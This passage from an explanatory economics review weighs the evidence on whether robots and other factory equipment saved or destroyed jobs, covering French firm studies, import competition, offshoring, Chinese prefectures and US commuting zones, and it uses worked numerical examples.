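In the industry with 1,000 workers, the main estimate implies a net loss of 32 jobs. If robots also drove a competitor with 30 workers out of business, the true loss would be 62. If instead a robot buyer with 50 workers would otherwise have closed and lost its customers to imports, the robots saved 50 jobs that the calculation omits, and the net effect would be a gain of 18. The calculation also omits firms that bought robots and went bankrupt before the end of 2015, and including them would make the result more negative.

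Closures can also distort the estimates for the firms that remain. When a pump maker closes because of a competitor's robots, some of its customers may go to other pump makers without robots. The estimates then understate how much competition from robots has harmed those firms.

To reverse a net loss of 3.2 per cent, the jobs robots saved by preventing closures would have to exceed those lost through closures by more than 3.2 per cent of the industry's employment. Robot buyers employed 20 per cent of the workers, so about one in six of their jobs would have had to be at firms that would otherwise have closed within five years. That seems high for a group that includes so many very large companies, which can shut a factory without going out of business. With a net loss of 0.8 per cent, one job in 25 would be enough, which is much easier to believe.

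### How firms can grow while their industry shrinks

Acemoglu and colleagues also built a theoretical model of when an automating firm gains jobs relative to its competitors while the industry loses them. It happens when

1 / [(σ − 1)(1 − θ)] < π < 1 / [(1 + ε)(1 − θ)].

Here σ measures how readily customers switch between firms, θ is the share of tasks already automated, and ε measures how much the supply of machines grows when they earn a higher return. The saving from automation, π, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the cost of labour to the cost of machines.

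If σ is 5, θ is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the condition requires π to lie between 0.42 and 1.11, which means that labour costs between 1.5 and 3 times as much as machines for the same task. If the saving is smaller, the automating firm can't cut its price enough to win the customers it needs to make up for the displaced work. If the saving is larger, the whole industry expands enough to employ more people. In between, the firm grows relative to its competitors, but the industry shrinks.

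The model has no foreign producers, so an automating firm can take customers only from domestic rivals. If some of its new customers used to buy imports, a smaller saving might be enough for the domestic industry to gain jobs.

### Building an instrument from foreign machine suppliers

Foreign competitors are central to the other French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand and Product Market Dynamics* (2023), in which Aghion, Antonin and colleagues examined French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017. The same team's Cato Institute brief described using progress at foreign machine suppliers to approximate a lottery for cheap equipment. They measure investment mainly by the value of all the industrial equipment and tools on a firm's balance sheet, from packaging machines to robots.

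The instrument in Aghion and colleagues' June 2022 draft works in five steps. The firms and amounts below are invented.

1. **Measure each supplier's progress.** Suppose other European countries' imports of German welding machines rise from €100 million in one five-year period to €150 million in the next, while their imports of Italian presses fall from €100 million to €80 million. The measure is (later − earlier) / (later + earlier), which gives 0.20 for the German machines and −0.11 for the Italian ones.
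2. **Record where each French firm used to buy its machines.** One firm bought 60 per cent of its imported machines from the German welding industry and 40 per cent from the Italian press makers. Another bought 40 per cent from the first and 60 per cent from the second.
3. **Multiply and add.** The first firm's instrument is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (−0.11), or 0.076. The second firm's is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × (−0.11), or 0.014.
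4. **Check whether the instrument predicts investment.** Suppose that, across many firms, a value 0.1 higher goes with 2 per cent more equipment.
5. **Compare employment in the same way and divide.** If a value 0.1 higher also goes with 0.74 per cent more jobs, the elasticity of employment to equipment is 0.74 / 2, or 0.37.

The first step uses rising imports from a supplier as a sign that its machines have become better or cheaper, since that is probably why customers in many countries would switch to it. Aghion and colleagues tracked 185 types of machine that Switzerland and EU countries other than France imported from 149 trading partners. They excluded French imports so that a French firm's own expansion could not make its supplier look more successful.

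The second step uses purchases from 1996 to 2000, before the changes in supply under study, because later purchases might result from a firm's growth instead of causing it. The old suppliers remain relevant because firms rarely switch. Firms that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier for 13.2 years on average.

The method needs many separate changes in supply. If 500 French firms all bought from the same German supplier, that supplier's success would be one piece of luck shared by all of them. Aghion and colleagues calculated that the variation in their firm-level data was equivalent to 268 equally important changes, and they allowed for shared luck among firms that bought from the same country.

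The biggest danger is a Europe-wide boom. If demand for cars rises everywhere, Spanish carmakers will import more German machinery and French carmakers will hire more people, even if the machines have not improved or become cheaper. To reduce this risk, Aghion and colleagues compared firms in the same broad industry and period, and allowed for changes affecting each supplying country and each group of products. They also tested whether the instrument predicted employment growth in an earlier period, which later progress by a supplier could not have caused.

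There is no sign that individual firms with successful suppliers were already growing faster. The estimate for earlier growth is about −0.3, with a standard error of nearly the same size. The same test is less convincing for whole industries, where the estimates range from 0.38 to 0.48 with standard errors of about 0.33. These estimates aren't significantly different from zero, but they are up to half the size of the main estimate for industries, and they are imprecise enough that the true figure could be as large as the main estimate.

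### Firms, industries and newcomers

Aghion and colleagues estimate that when a firm invests in 10 per cent more equipment because its supplier has improved, it employs about 3.7 per cent more people, an elasticity of 0.37 (standard error 0.13). For whole industries the elasticity is 0.93 (standard error 0.17).

The elasticity is more than twice as high for the industry as for the firm. It should be lower for the industry if automating firms took customers mainly from their French competitors. Aghion and colleagues describe the two estimates as statistically indistinguishable, but that seems too cautious. The estimates differ by 0.56. If they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.21, and the difference would be significant at the usual level.

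Much of the difference may come from firms that opened or closed. The main firm-level data include only firms that operated continuously from 1995 to 2017, while the industry data include every firm. When Aghion and colleagues limited the industry data to firms that existed throughout, the elasticity fell to between 0.53 and 0.59, which is not significantly higher than the estimate for individual firms.

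In a hypothetical example, two industries have 1,000 workers each, and machines become cheaper only in the first. In both, firms employing 900 of the workers survive and keep the same number of staff. A firm with the other 100 workers closes in the second industry, while its counterpart in the first buys the cheaper machines and stays open with all 100. The first industry ends with 1,000 workers and the second with 900. The cheaper machines therefore save 100 jobs without raising employment at any surviving firm.

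The totals would be the same if the firm had closed in both industries and a new firm with 100 workers had opened in the first. So we can't use the gap between 0.93 and roughly 0.55 to work out how many firms automation saved, because it combines prevented closures with new openings and subtracts any closures that automation caused. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the estimate for continuing firms has a standard error of more than 0.2. Even so, it is some of the best available evidence that a sample of only surviving firms can understate the jobs associated with investment in machinery.

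Aghion and colleagues also found that a firm's investment reduced employment at its French competitors. The elasticity is about −0.01, so 10 per cent more equipment at one firm goes with 0.1 per cent fewer jobs at its competitors combined. The firm's own employment rises by 3.7 per cent, but if its competitors together employed more than about 36 times as many people as the firm, they would lose more jobs than it gained.

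That calculation would suggest large job losses in many industries, but Aghion and colleagues found gains when they measured industries directly. One possible reason for the conflict is that the estimate for competitors compares firms within the same industry. Suppose three firms have 100 workers each, and one grows to 120 without affecting the others. The growing firm's competitors haven't grown, while each of the other two firms has competitors that grew by 10 per cent on average. Comparing the three would link growth at one firm to weaker growth at its competitors, even though nobody had lost a job. Aghion and colleagues report similar results without the industry controls, so this may not be the whole explanation. Still, the direct industry estimates are a safer guide to the total effect.

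### French customers, foreign rivals

A French industry can employ more people even if some of its firms shrink, as long as others win enough business from abroad. Aghion and colleagues tested this by grouping industries by the share of French customers' purchases that was imported. They compared changes in equipment with changes in employment and sales between 1996 and 2017. The table shows the elasticities, with standard errors in brackets. The last column assumes that the two estimates in each row are independent.

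| Outcome | More import competition | Less import competition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry employment | 0.404 (0.055) | 0.171 (0.133) | 0.233 (0.144) |
| Industry sales | 0.510 (0.084) | 0.188 (0.121) | 0.322 (0.147) |
| Firm employment | 0.316 (0.017) | 0.327 (0.012) | −0.011 (0.021) |
| Firm sales | 0.287 (0.019) | 0.377 (0.014) | −0.090 (0.024) |

Aghion and colleagues concluded that investment raised industry employment only where import competition was strong. In the top row, the estimate for those industries is clearly above zero and the estimate for less exposed industries is not. But this doesn't prove that the two differ, because the difference of 0.233 is only 1.6 times its standard error. The true elasticity in the less exposed industries could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.43, which is above the estimate for the more exposed industries.

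The evidence on sales is stronger, since the difference between the two groups of industries is about 2.2 times its standard error and would usually count as significant. Individual firms don't show this pattern. A firm's investment was associated with about the same gain in employment in both groups, and with a larger gain in sales where import competition was weaker. We would expect this if automating firms took business from competitors in both groups, but those competitors were more often French in industries with few imports.

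These comparisons don't use the instrument, so they show only that equipment and employment grew together. An industry that won new export orders, for example, might have bought machines and hired people to fill them. The study's evidence that investment raises employment in the average industry is therefore stronger than its evidence that foreign competition explains the increase.

Prices provide a further check. If customers' willingness to switch between producers is σ, a 1 per cent price cut raises the value of sales by σ − 1 per cent. Aghion and colleagues estimated that 1 per cent more equipment lowered an industry's prices by about 0.18 per cent and raised its sales by about 0.80 per cent. This implies that σ is about 5.5. (Their draft gives 6.25, apparently because it uses the estimate for employment instead of the one for sales.)

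Other economists have estimated values of about 4 to 7.5 for switching between the same kind of product from different countries. For switching between the products of different industries, their estimates are close to 1, and at a value of 1 a price cut doesn't raise the value of sales. If French pumps become cheaper, French customers may well buy them instead of German pumps, but they won't buy many more pumps instead of furniture. The price and sales estimates are therefore easier to explain if the industry took customers from foreign producers.

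In that case, some of the jobs gained in France were lost elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues point out that their results don't show what happened to employment across all countries. A job that moves from a German factory to a French one is a gain for France, but economists shouldn't count it as a gain when estimating automation's effect on jobs in Europe.

### Why the two French results differ

One of the two studies covers all equipment, and the other covers only robots. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that robots account for less than 0.3 per cent of spending on equipment, so a study of all equipment is weak evidence about robots in particular. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the broader study found job gains because equipment in general is more likely than robots to complement workers.

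This is probably an important part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that firms that bought robots grew, and their negative result comes from the losses at competitors. Industries that adopt robots don't always lose jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a research review, describes a Japanese study by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, which found that cheaper robots raised both robot use and employment in the industries that adopted them, because production expanded.

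The studies also cover different periods. Acemoglu and colleagues followed firms for only five years, soon after a deep recession. In a separate event study, Aghion and colleagues found that the gain in employment after a large investment roughly doubled over ten years. A five-year study might count the jobs lost at competitors but miss some of the later growth at automating firms. But competitors' losses could also keep growing, so a longer study of robots wouldn't necessarily have found a gain.

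Firm closures also matter, because only the broader study includes them in its industry totals. But omitting them can't by itself explain the difference in results, since Aghion and colleagues still found a positive effect when they limited their industry data to firms that existed throughout the period.

The two groups also identified cause and effect differently. Aghion and colleagues use an instrument for their main industry estimate, although the test on earlier growth leaves some doubt about the instrument. Acemoglu and colleagues don't use one, and the size of their estimate depends heavily on which firms they compare. Their result is better evidence that robots harm some competitors than that robots reduce employment across the industry.

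Foreign competition may help explain why automation has different effects in different countries, but both of these studies cover manufacturing in France. It could explain their opposite results only if robot buyers took customers mainly from French firms while buyers of other machinery took them mainly from foreign firms, which neither study tests.

Later publications haven't settled the disagreement. The robot study appeared in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* in 2020. In July 2026, RePEc's page for co-author Xavier Jaravel still listed the broader study only as a working paper. Bonfiglioli and colleagues published their results in *The Economic Journal* in 2024, but those results cover individual firms, not industry totals.

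A more direct test would recalculate the job gains and losses from robots separately for industries with strong and weak import competition, including firms that opened or closed. If firms using robots mainly take business from foreign producers where imports are common, the net job loss should shrink or disappear in those industries. If the loss is just as large there, the explanation is more likely to be the difference between robots and other machines, or how the two studies separate cause from effect.

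## Import competition and offshoring

People who argue that robots saved a factory usually mean that foreign competition would otherwise have closed it. Trade economists can partly check this claim because cheap imports threaten every factory in an industry, whether or not it has automated. The factories that did not automate give some idea of what would have happened to the others without robots.

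Suppose a country begins importing large numbers of cheap pumps, while its valve makers face no new competition. The table shows how many of every 100 factories close within five years, using invented figures.

| Factories | With old machines | With modern machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump makers | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Valve makers | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Extra closures among pump makers | 20 | 10 | 10 |

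Even among valve makers, factories with modern machines close less often, perhaps because they have better managers. With that general advantage removed, the bottom row shows that imports closed an extra 20 in every 100 pump factories with old machines, but only an extra 10 in every 100 with modern ones. If imports would also have closed an extra 20 in every 100 of the modern pump factories without their machines, the machines saved 10 in every 100 of them.

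### Which American factories survived low-wage imports

Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Survival of the best fit*, made this kind of comparison using US Census Bureau records of about 245,000 factories between 1977 and 1997. They followed each factory from one five-yearly census to the next and didn't count a change of owner as a closure.

They counted a country as low-wage if its output per person was below 5 per cent of the American level, which included China and India. For each industry they calculated

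low-wage import share = imports from low-wage countries / (all imports + domestic production − exports).

The denominator is the total American customers bought. If they spent $100 million on pumps, including $8 million on pumps from China and India, the share would be 8 per cent.

An increase of 4.7 percentage points in this share (one standard deviation, a measure of spread) raised the average factory's chance of closing within five years by 2.2 points, from about 27 per cent to 29 per cent. Factories with higher capital intensity, which Bernard and colleagues measured as the value of buildings and machinery per production worker, were less vulnerable. In an industry with average exposure to low-wage imports, a factory whose capital intensity was one standard deviation above average was 1.3 points less likely to close than the average factory. The difference was 2.8 points where the import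 share was 4.7 points higher.

The additional imports were therefore associated with 22 more closures for every 1,000 average factories, but only about seven more for every 1,000 capital-intensive ones. If equipment caused the whole difference, it saved 15 factories in 1,000, offsetting about two-thirds of the extra risk. That is modest compared with the roughly 270 in 1,000 that would have closed anyway. The number saved might have been larger in later decades, because low-wage countries still supplied only about 6 per cent of American manufacturing imports around 1990.

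Imports also slowed job growth at factories that stayed open. The same 4.7-point increase reduced their annual employment growth by about 2 percentage points, and by less at capital-intensive factories. From these results, Bernard and colleagues attributed about 94,000 of the 674,689 manufacturing jobs lost in their sample, or 14 per cent, to imports from low-wage countries. They cautioned that this figure doesn't fully account for closures, because it comes from factories that survived.

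Imports may rise because domestic factories are failing for other reasons, which would exaggerate the estimated harm from imports. To allow for this, Bernard and colleagues used tariffs and freight costs as instruments for imports. The estimated effect on closures became about ten times larger, and capital-intensive factories still had an advantage. But they warned that measurement error might have inflated these figures, and relied on the smaller estimates made without instruments. When they used the instruments to study employment growth, the estimated benefit of capital intensity was no longer significant.

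Bernard and colleagues suggest that a factory with a lot of equipment per worker probably makes different products from a factory with little, even if the census puts both in the same industry. They didn't conclude that the machines themselves had kept factories open. A mill that weaves fabric for airbags, for example, competes less with Bangladeshi factories than a mill that weaves cotton for shirts does. The shirt-cloth mill might not survive even if it bought robots.

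Factories can also respond to imports by making something else. In each five-year period, about 8 per cent of the surviving factories moved into a different industry, where low-wage countries' share of the market was on average 5.6 percentage points lower than in the old one. An owner who says that a factory had to automate or close may be overlooking this option, although changing products may also require new machines.

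### Chinese competition and technology in Europe

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, used more direct measures of technology: patents, computers per worker and total factor productivity, which is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Their data covered firms and workplaces in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007, when Chinese exports were growing much faster.

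When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, employment at firms in that industry fell by 3.6 per cent. Firms that started with more technology lost fewer jobs, whichever measure of technology Bloom and colleagues used.

They then checked which firms open in 2000 had closed by 2005. Among firms that had ever applied for a patent, a 10-percentage-point rise in China's import share was associated with a 0.57-percentage-point rise in the chance of closing. Only 2.3 per cent of these firms closed, so that would be about a quarter more closures, but the estimate isn't statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that firms with few patents were more likely to close under Chinese competition than firms with many. Having more computers or higher productivity seemed to offer similar protection. For computers, most of the difference came from the fifth of workplaces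 that had the fewest.

The growth in Chinese imports could itself depend on European technology, because China would find it harder to sell to countries whose manufacturers had just improved their products. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied the textile and clothing industries, where Europe had long limited Chinese imports through quotas. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, Europe removed the quotas in two stages, in 2002 and 2005. Chinese imports of the affected products rose by 240 per cent on average.

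The quotas had covered very similar products unevenly. They applied to 77 per cent of cotton fabrics but 2 per cent of wool fabrics, and to all women's dresses but only 5 per cent of men's trousers. Bloom and colleagues argued that this pattern reflected industries' bargaining power in the 1950s and 1960s, so it was unlikely to be related to technology in 2000. Dressmakers faced a surge of Chinese competition after 2001 that trouser makers largely escaped, for reasons that had little to do with how modern the firms were.

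Using the quotas as an instrument, Bloom and colleagues again found that firms with more technology lost fewer jobs, although the estimate for patents became less precise. None of the three measures of technology had a statistically significant effect on survival, and the estimate for computers had the wrong sign. There were too few closures to learn much from, with only 37 in the sample used for patents. The study's best evidence is therefore about job losses at firms that stayed open, and it doesn't settle whether technology prevented closures.

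Chinese competition also seemed to make firms adopt more technology. A 10-point increase in China's import share was associated with 3.2 per cent more patents, and computer use rose too. This makes low-technology firms a less reliable guide to what would have happened without the technology. Some firms that had little technology in 2000 may have survived because they bought more in response to imports. The closure rate among such firms would then understate how many would have closed if none had modernised.

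Other economists dispute the effect on patents. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, pointed out that the average number of patents per firm in the data fell by 94 per cent both at the firms most exposed to China and at firms that didn't compete with China. Their *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"* (2020) identified several coding errors in an important check of the patent results and found no statistically significant effect after correcting them. They concluded in FREE Policy Briefs that Chinese competition probably did not significantly increase European innovation.

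This criticism weakens the claim that competition pushed firms to innovate, and it is a reason to put more weight on the results for computers and productivity than on those for patents. It doesn't directly concern whether firms with more technology lost fewer jobs.

### Did technology protect firms, or did strong firms have more technology?

The quotas make the rise in imports close to random, but not which firms use technology. Suppose 100 well-run firms have computers and 100 badly run firms don't, and the computers make no difference to survival. If Chinese competition closes 5 of the well-run firms and 20 of the others, the data will look the same as if computers had saved 15 firms.

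One result in the American study counts against the explanation that capital intensity is only a sign of a strong factory. Capital-intensive factories had a greater survival advantage in industries with many imports from low-wage countries. If this only reflected their general strength, we would expect the same pattern for productive factories. Productive factories were less likely to close in general, but their advantage was no greater in those industries. However, Bernard and colleagues had only one observation for many factories, which made productivity hard to measure, and in Europe more productive firms did seem better protected from Chinese competition.

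The two studies also differ on equipment. When Bloom and colleagues controlled for capital per worker and wages alongside patents, patents still protected jobs, but capital and wages had no significant effect. When they instead gave each firm its own employment trend, the estimated benefit of patents fell almost to zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include a large benefit or a negative effect. Only the benefit of productivity remained statistically significant.

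Neither study measures automation directly. A patent may protect a new fabric rather than a new machine, and an office computer doesn't replace a weaver. A better test would combine a sudden change in imports with a separate reason why some firms automated and others didn't. The French study of industrial equipment had both, but when it compared industries with more and less import competition, it didn't use its instrument for automation.

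### Did moving some jobs abroad save the rest?

A firm under pressure from imports can also offshore, or move part of its production to another country. If the pump factory sends its casting work to Mexico and cuts 40 of its 100 jobs, the owner may say that the move saved the other 60. As with robots, that is true only if the factory would otherwise have closed. Like automation, offshoring has both a displacement effect and a productivity effect, which comes from cheaper parts.

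Two studies of American multinationals reach different conclusions about which effect is larger. Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, used treaties that stop two governments from taxing the same profits. A new treaty makes expanding in the other country more attractive to American companies, regardless of demand for their products. The counterfactual is therefore a similar opportunity to expand without the tax advantage. When a company's foreign affiliates employed 10 per cent more people because of a treaty, its American parent employed about 1.3 per cent more. At that rate, a company with 1,000 workers abroad and 5,000 at home would add 100 jobs abroad and 65 at home. The gains for whole industries and regions were smaller.

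In *Multinationals, Offshoring, and the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2020) compared American factories that became part of a multinational between 1993 and 2011 with similar factories that didn't, which served as the counterfactual. The factories that joined a multinational lost jobs, while their parent companies bought more parts from abroad. Multinationals accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment over the period, more than their share of the jobs. This figure includes declines from all causes, so it doesn't estimate how many jobs were lost to offshoring.

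Both results can be right. A company that opens a factory in Poland to serve Polish customers may need more designers and managers in the United States, while one that moves casting to Mexico and ships the parts home needs fewer American foundry workers. The treaty study covers everyone the parent company employs in the United States, so new office jobs can offset lost factory jobs. The factory study covers only manufacturing.

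Each design also has a weakness for studying firms in danger of closing. A tax treaty mainly affects companies that already operate abroad, so the results may not apply to a struggling firm considering its first foreign factory. In the factory comparison, a company may have gone abroad because its costs in the United States were too high, so its factories there might have lost jobs anyway.

### When robots replace workers in another country

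Robots and offshoring can both cut jobs at home. But firms can also use robots to do work they had already sent abroad, and bring some of it back, which economists call reshoring. *Robots, Offshoring, and Welfare*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, analyses how reshoring changes the effect of automation on workers in a rich country.

In their model, making a product takes many tasks. Foreign workers do a share λ of them, because they are cheaper, and domestic workers do the rest. Robots can do a share κ of the tasks, and ξ is the proportion of those tasks that had gone abroad. If foreign wages are high enough for robots to be cheaper than foreign workers, the shares of tasks left for people are

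domestic workers: 1 − λ − κ(1 − ξ)

foreign workers: λ − κξ.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, foreign workers do 40 of them, and robots take over 20.

| Automated tasks that had been done abroad | Tasks left at home | Tasks left abroad | Home tasks per foreign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| None of the 20 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 5 of the 20 | 45 | 35 | 1.29 |
| 10 of the 20 | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
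| All 20 | 60 | 20 | 3.00 |

The last column matters because the domestic wage relative to the foreign wage rises and falls with it. If more than 40 per cent of the automated tasks had been done abroad (40 per cent being foreign workers' share of all tasks), the relative domestic wage rises and domestic workers are sure to gain. If the share is lower, the relative domestic wage falls and imported parts become more expensive for domestic workers. Domestic wages may then fall even though robots have made production more efficient.

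When foreign workers are cheaper than robots, firms automate only the tasks done at home. As foreign wages rise or robots become cheaper, firms may start to automate the tasks they sent abroad. The jobs at risk from robots could therefore shift over time from domestic to foreign ones.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues compared 722 American commuting zones (groups of counties where people live and work) between 1990 and 2015 to see which workers robots had replaced. Robots reduced manufacturing employment overall. The losses were concentrated in occupations that robots could do but that firms could not easily send abroad. Occupations suitable for both robots and offshoring had no significant losses, as we would expect if many of the workers robots replaced in those occupations were abroad.

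Manufacturing also lost fewer jobs in areas whose industries relied more on imported parts. On average, imports made up about 5 per cent of the parts and materials that local industries bought. The estimates imply that the job losses would disappear where that share reached about 11 per cent. In the 5 per cent of areas most exposed to offshoring, robots were associated with a rise in manufacturing employment. Industries with faster growth in robot imports tended to reduce their use of foreign parts.

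The study compares areas with more and less offshoring without using an instrument, so other differences between these areas may affect the results. It also doesn't observe which industry used each imported robot. Bonfiglioli and colleagues divided the national total of imported robots among industries according to their machinery imports, so an industry that imported many packaging machines would appear to have imported many robots. They reported that their measure closely matched the International Federation of Robotics' counts, but the results may still partly reflect other machines.

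If robots bring work home, workers abroad should lose jobs. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, tested this in Mexico, which makes many goods and parts for American companies. He compared Mexican local labour markets whose industries were more or less exposed to robots in the United States, and found that American robots substantially reduced Mexican employment between 1990 and 2015. The effect was largest for low-educated machine operators in manufacturing.

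Bonfiglioli and colleagues cite similar evidence from Brazil and Colombia. They also cite Stapleton and Webb's study of Spanish firms, in which robots had the opposite effect, increasing imports and activity abroad. A firm that sells more because of its robots may need more foreign parts, even if each product contains fewer of them.

The effect of reshoring on employment depends on which countries' jobs are counted. Suppose the pump company employs 40 people in its Mexican foundry, then closes the foundry and does the same work with robots and 15 new staff in Ohio. American payroll records would correctly show a gain of 15 jobs, but the company's total employment across both countries would fall by 25. A government that subsidises robots to bring manufacturing home may therefore create jobs for its own citizens while eliminating more jobs abroad.

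### Robots in Chinese cities when exports slowed

Chinese manufacturers now face a shock from abroad, as American and European manufacturers did earlier, and robots may help them withstand it. *China has an army of robots on its side in the tariff war*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Star in April 2025, described how automation was lowering Chinese factories' costs and keeping many export prices competitive despite President Trump's tariffs. Lower prices could protect jobs by preserving exports, but the robots also displace workers.

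The closest estimate of the net effect uses data from before the trade war. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) studied 296 Chinese prefectures (cities and their surrounding areas) between 2010 and 2016, when growth in China's manufacturing exports fell from 30 per cent a year to −7 per cent. They asked whether prefectures that had imported more robots by 2010 lost fewer jobs when exports slowed.

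Problems within China might have reduced both exports and employment, so economists studying Chinese prefectures used shift-share instruments rather than simply comparing exports. They predicted each prefecture's exports from the products it sold abroad in 2010 and changes in other countries' trade. They predicted its robot use from the number of robots each industry had installed in other countries.

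Robots reduced the job losses from export shocks. Ma and colleagues compared a prefecture at the 25th percentile of robot use, which had no robots, with one at the 75th, which had 1.7 robots per 1,000 workers. For an average export shock, employment in the second prefecture was higher by about 0.16 per cent of the population, or 1,600 jobs per million people. The result held when they extended the data to 2019, which includes the start of the trade war. They left the added years out of their main analysis because the tariffs might have affected the results in other ways, so the study is weak evidence about the trade war.

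Some of the paper's numbers look wrong. It gives an average of about 15 robots per 1,000 workers in 2010. At that rate, one prefecture with a million workers would have had 15,000 robots, about as many as all of China installed that year. The customs records may include simpler equipment, which would make them more useful for ranking prefectures than for counting robots. Ma and colleagues also report that robots raised wages by 0.311 log points, or about 36 per cent, in the longer period. They seem to have forgotten to divide by 100, as they did in a similar calculation for employment, so the intended figure is probably about 0.3 per cent.

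Other research on China finds that robots reduced employment. According to Fortune (2022), a study of more than 15,000 Chinese families found that exposure to robots lowered employment by 7.5 per cent and hourly wages by 9 per cent, while people who kept their jobs worked longer hours. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (2019) also reports large losses in Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016. The findings may differ partly because researchers asked different questions, since robots could reduce employment on average and still help a city through a fall in exports. But Ma and colleagues also found that employment grew more in prefectures with more robots, which is harder to reconcile with the other results.

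Their data on firms suggest how robots might have protected jobs. When exports slowed, firms in prefectures with more robots increased their sales within China compared with firms elsewhere, while robots made no significant difference to their exports. These firms also reduced net hiring less, and robots were associated with more hiring of university-educated managers.

Firms that adopted robots may have taken their new Chinese customers from other Chinese firms. In the prefecture of Huizhou, about 20 per cent of firms have adopted robots, while in Qianjiang none have. Suppose each prefecture loses 100 jobs because of falling exports, and Huizhou's firms then take enough domestic customers from Qianjiang's to shift 50 jobs from Qianjiang to Huizhou. Huizhou ends up with 50 fewer jobs and Qianjiang with 150 fewer. Robots have saved 50 jobs in Huizhou and eliminated 50 in Qianjiang, so the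 two prefectures together have still lost 200, but comparing them would suggest that robots saved 100 jobs in Huizhou.

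## Regional comparisons and economy-wide models

Comparing Huizhou with Qianjiang can exaggerate the benefits of robots because it ignores jobs that moved between the two places. Economists still compare regions because a region's employment total reflects changes that studies of firms often miss. When a factory closes, its jobs disappear from the total, even if the factory drops out of the researcher's sample of firms. If a welder loses a factory job and finds work at a nearby warehouse, the total stays the same.

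A regional employment total also includes local rivals, so it counts any jobs they lose as well as any that automating firms add. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 increased employment by 15 per cent relative to similar plants in the same industry and labour market. The plants without robots lost jobs, apparently because of competition from the adopters.

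### Effects that regions share

Regional comparisons miss effects that reach every region. Suppose factories in region A install robots and factories in region B do not. The table shows three possible outcomes, measured in jobs.

| What the robots do | Change in A | Change in B | A minus B | Both regions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 20 workers in A | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Replace 20 workers in A, but lower prices add 5 jobs in each region | −15 | +5 | −20 | −10 |
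| Replace 20 workers in A, but win A 15 jobs from B | −5 | −15 | +10 | −20 |

The comparison in the second row misses the ten jobs that lower prices create, because those jobs are split evenly between the two regions. In the third row, the comparison suggests that robots created ten jobs, although they eliminated 20.

Using more regions doesn't solve the problem. If the 15 jobs in the third row were lost across 100 other regions, each would lose so few that the comparison would show a loss of about five jobs in A, even though the country would still have lost 20.

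### Robots in American commuting zones

The best-known regional estimates come from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, who compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States. Nobody had recorded how many robots each zone used, so they calculated its exposure:

exposure = sum over industries of [industry's share of local jobs × extra robots per thousand workers in that industry].

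Suppose 5 per cent of a zone's jobs are in car making, where robots increased by 60 per thousand workers, and 10 per cent are in metal products, where robots increased by 8 per thousand. If no other industry added robots, the zone's exposure is 0.05 × 60 + 0.10 × 8, or 3.8 robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots each industry would have added to keep pace with its growing output.

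This shift-share measure combines local job shares from 1970, before robots were common, with robot figures from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robot adoption as an instrument for American adoption because American carmakers might have bought robots in response to higher union wages, which could also reduce employment directly. Those wages wouldn't explain why factories in Italy or Sweden bought robots too.

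Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the average American increase between 1993 and 2007, reduced the share of a commuting zone's population in private employment by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.09) and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent. The employment estimate amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, relative to other zones.

Many of those jobs were outside factories. In a version of the estimate that uses European exposure directly, employment fell by 0.45 points, and manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 of that. Construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs, probably because people who had lost work or taken pay cuts spent less locally. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate would have reflected only a small part of the job losses.

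### Chinese imports and car towns

Chinese imports were also eliminating jobs in these years, so Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for each zone's exposure to them. Adding this control and one for routine jobs changed the employment estimate only from −0.38 to −0.39. Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different industries. Within manufacturing, robots tended to spread less in industries where Chinese imports grew faster (the correlation was −0.39). By a comparable calculation, Chinese imports reduced the employment share by about 1 percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did.

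The estimate for robots already includes jobs saved at any factories that robots kept open. Employment did worse in the zones most exposed to robots than elsewhere, so the jobs saved and created in those zones were too few to make up for the jobs lost. But robots tended to spread in industries with less growth in Chinese imports, so the result is weak evidence about factories that those imports would have closed without robots.

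A bigger concern is the car industry, which used 38 per cent of all robots. Car making's share of local jobs explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure, so anything else that hurt car towns could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated the effects of robots in car making and in other industries separately. The estimates were −0.46 for car making and −0.37 for other industries, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The main result also held when they left out the most exposed zones, including Detroit.

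They also checked whether exposed zones were already declining between 1970 and 1990, and their main test found no sign that they were. When they gave every zone equal weight regardless of population, the estimate for the earlier period was −0.22, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is over two-fifths of the equivalent estimate for the later period, so this version of the test is less reassuring.

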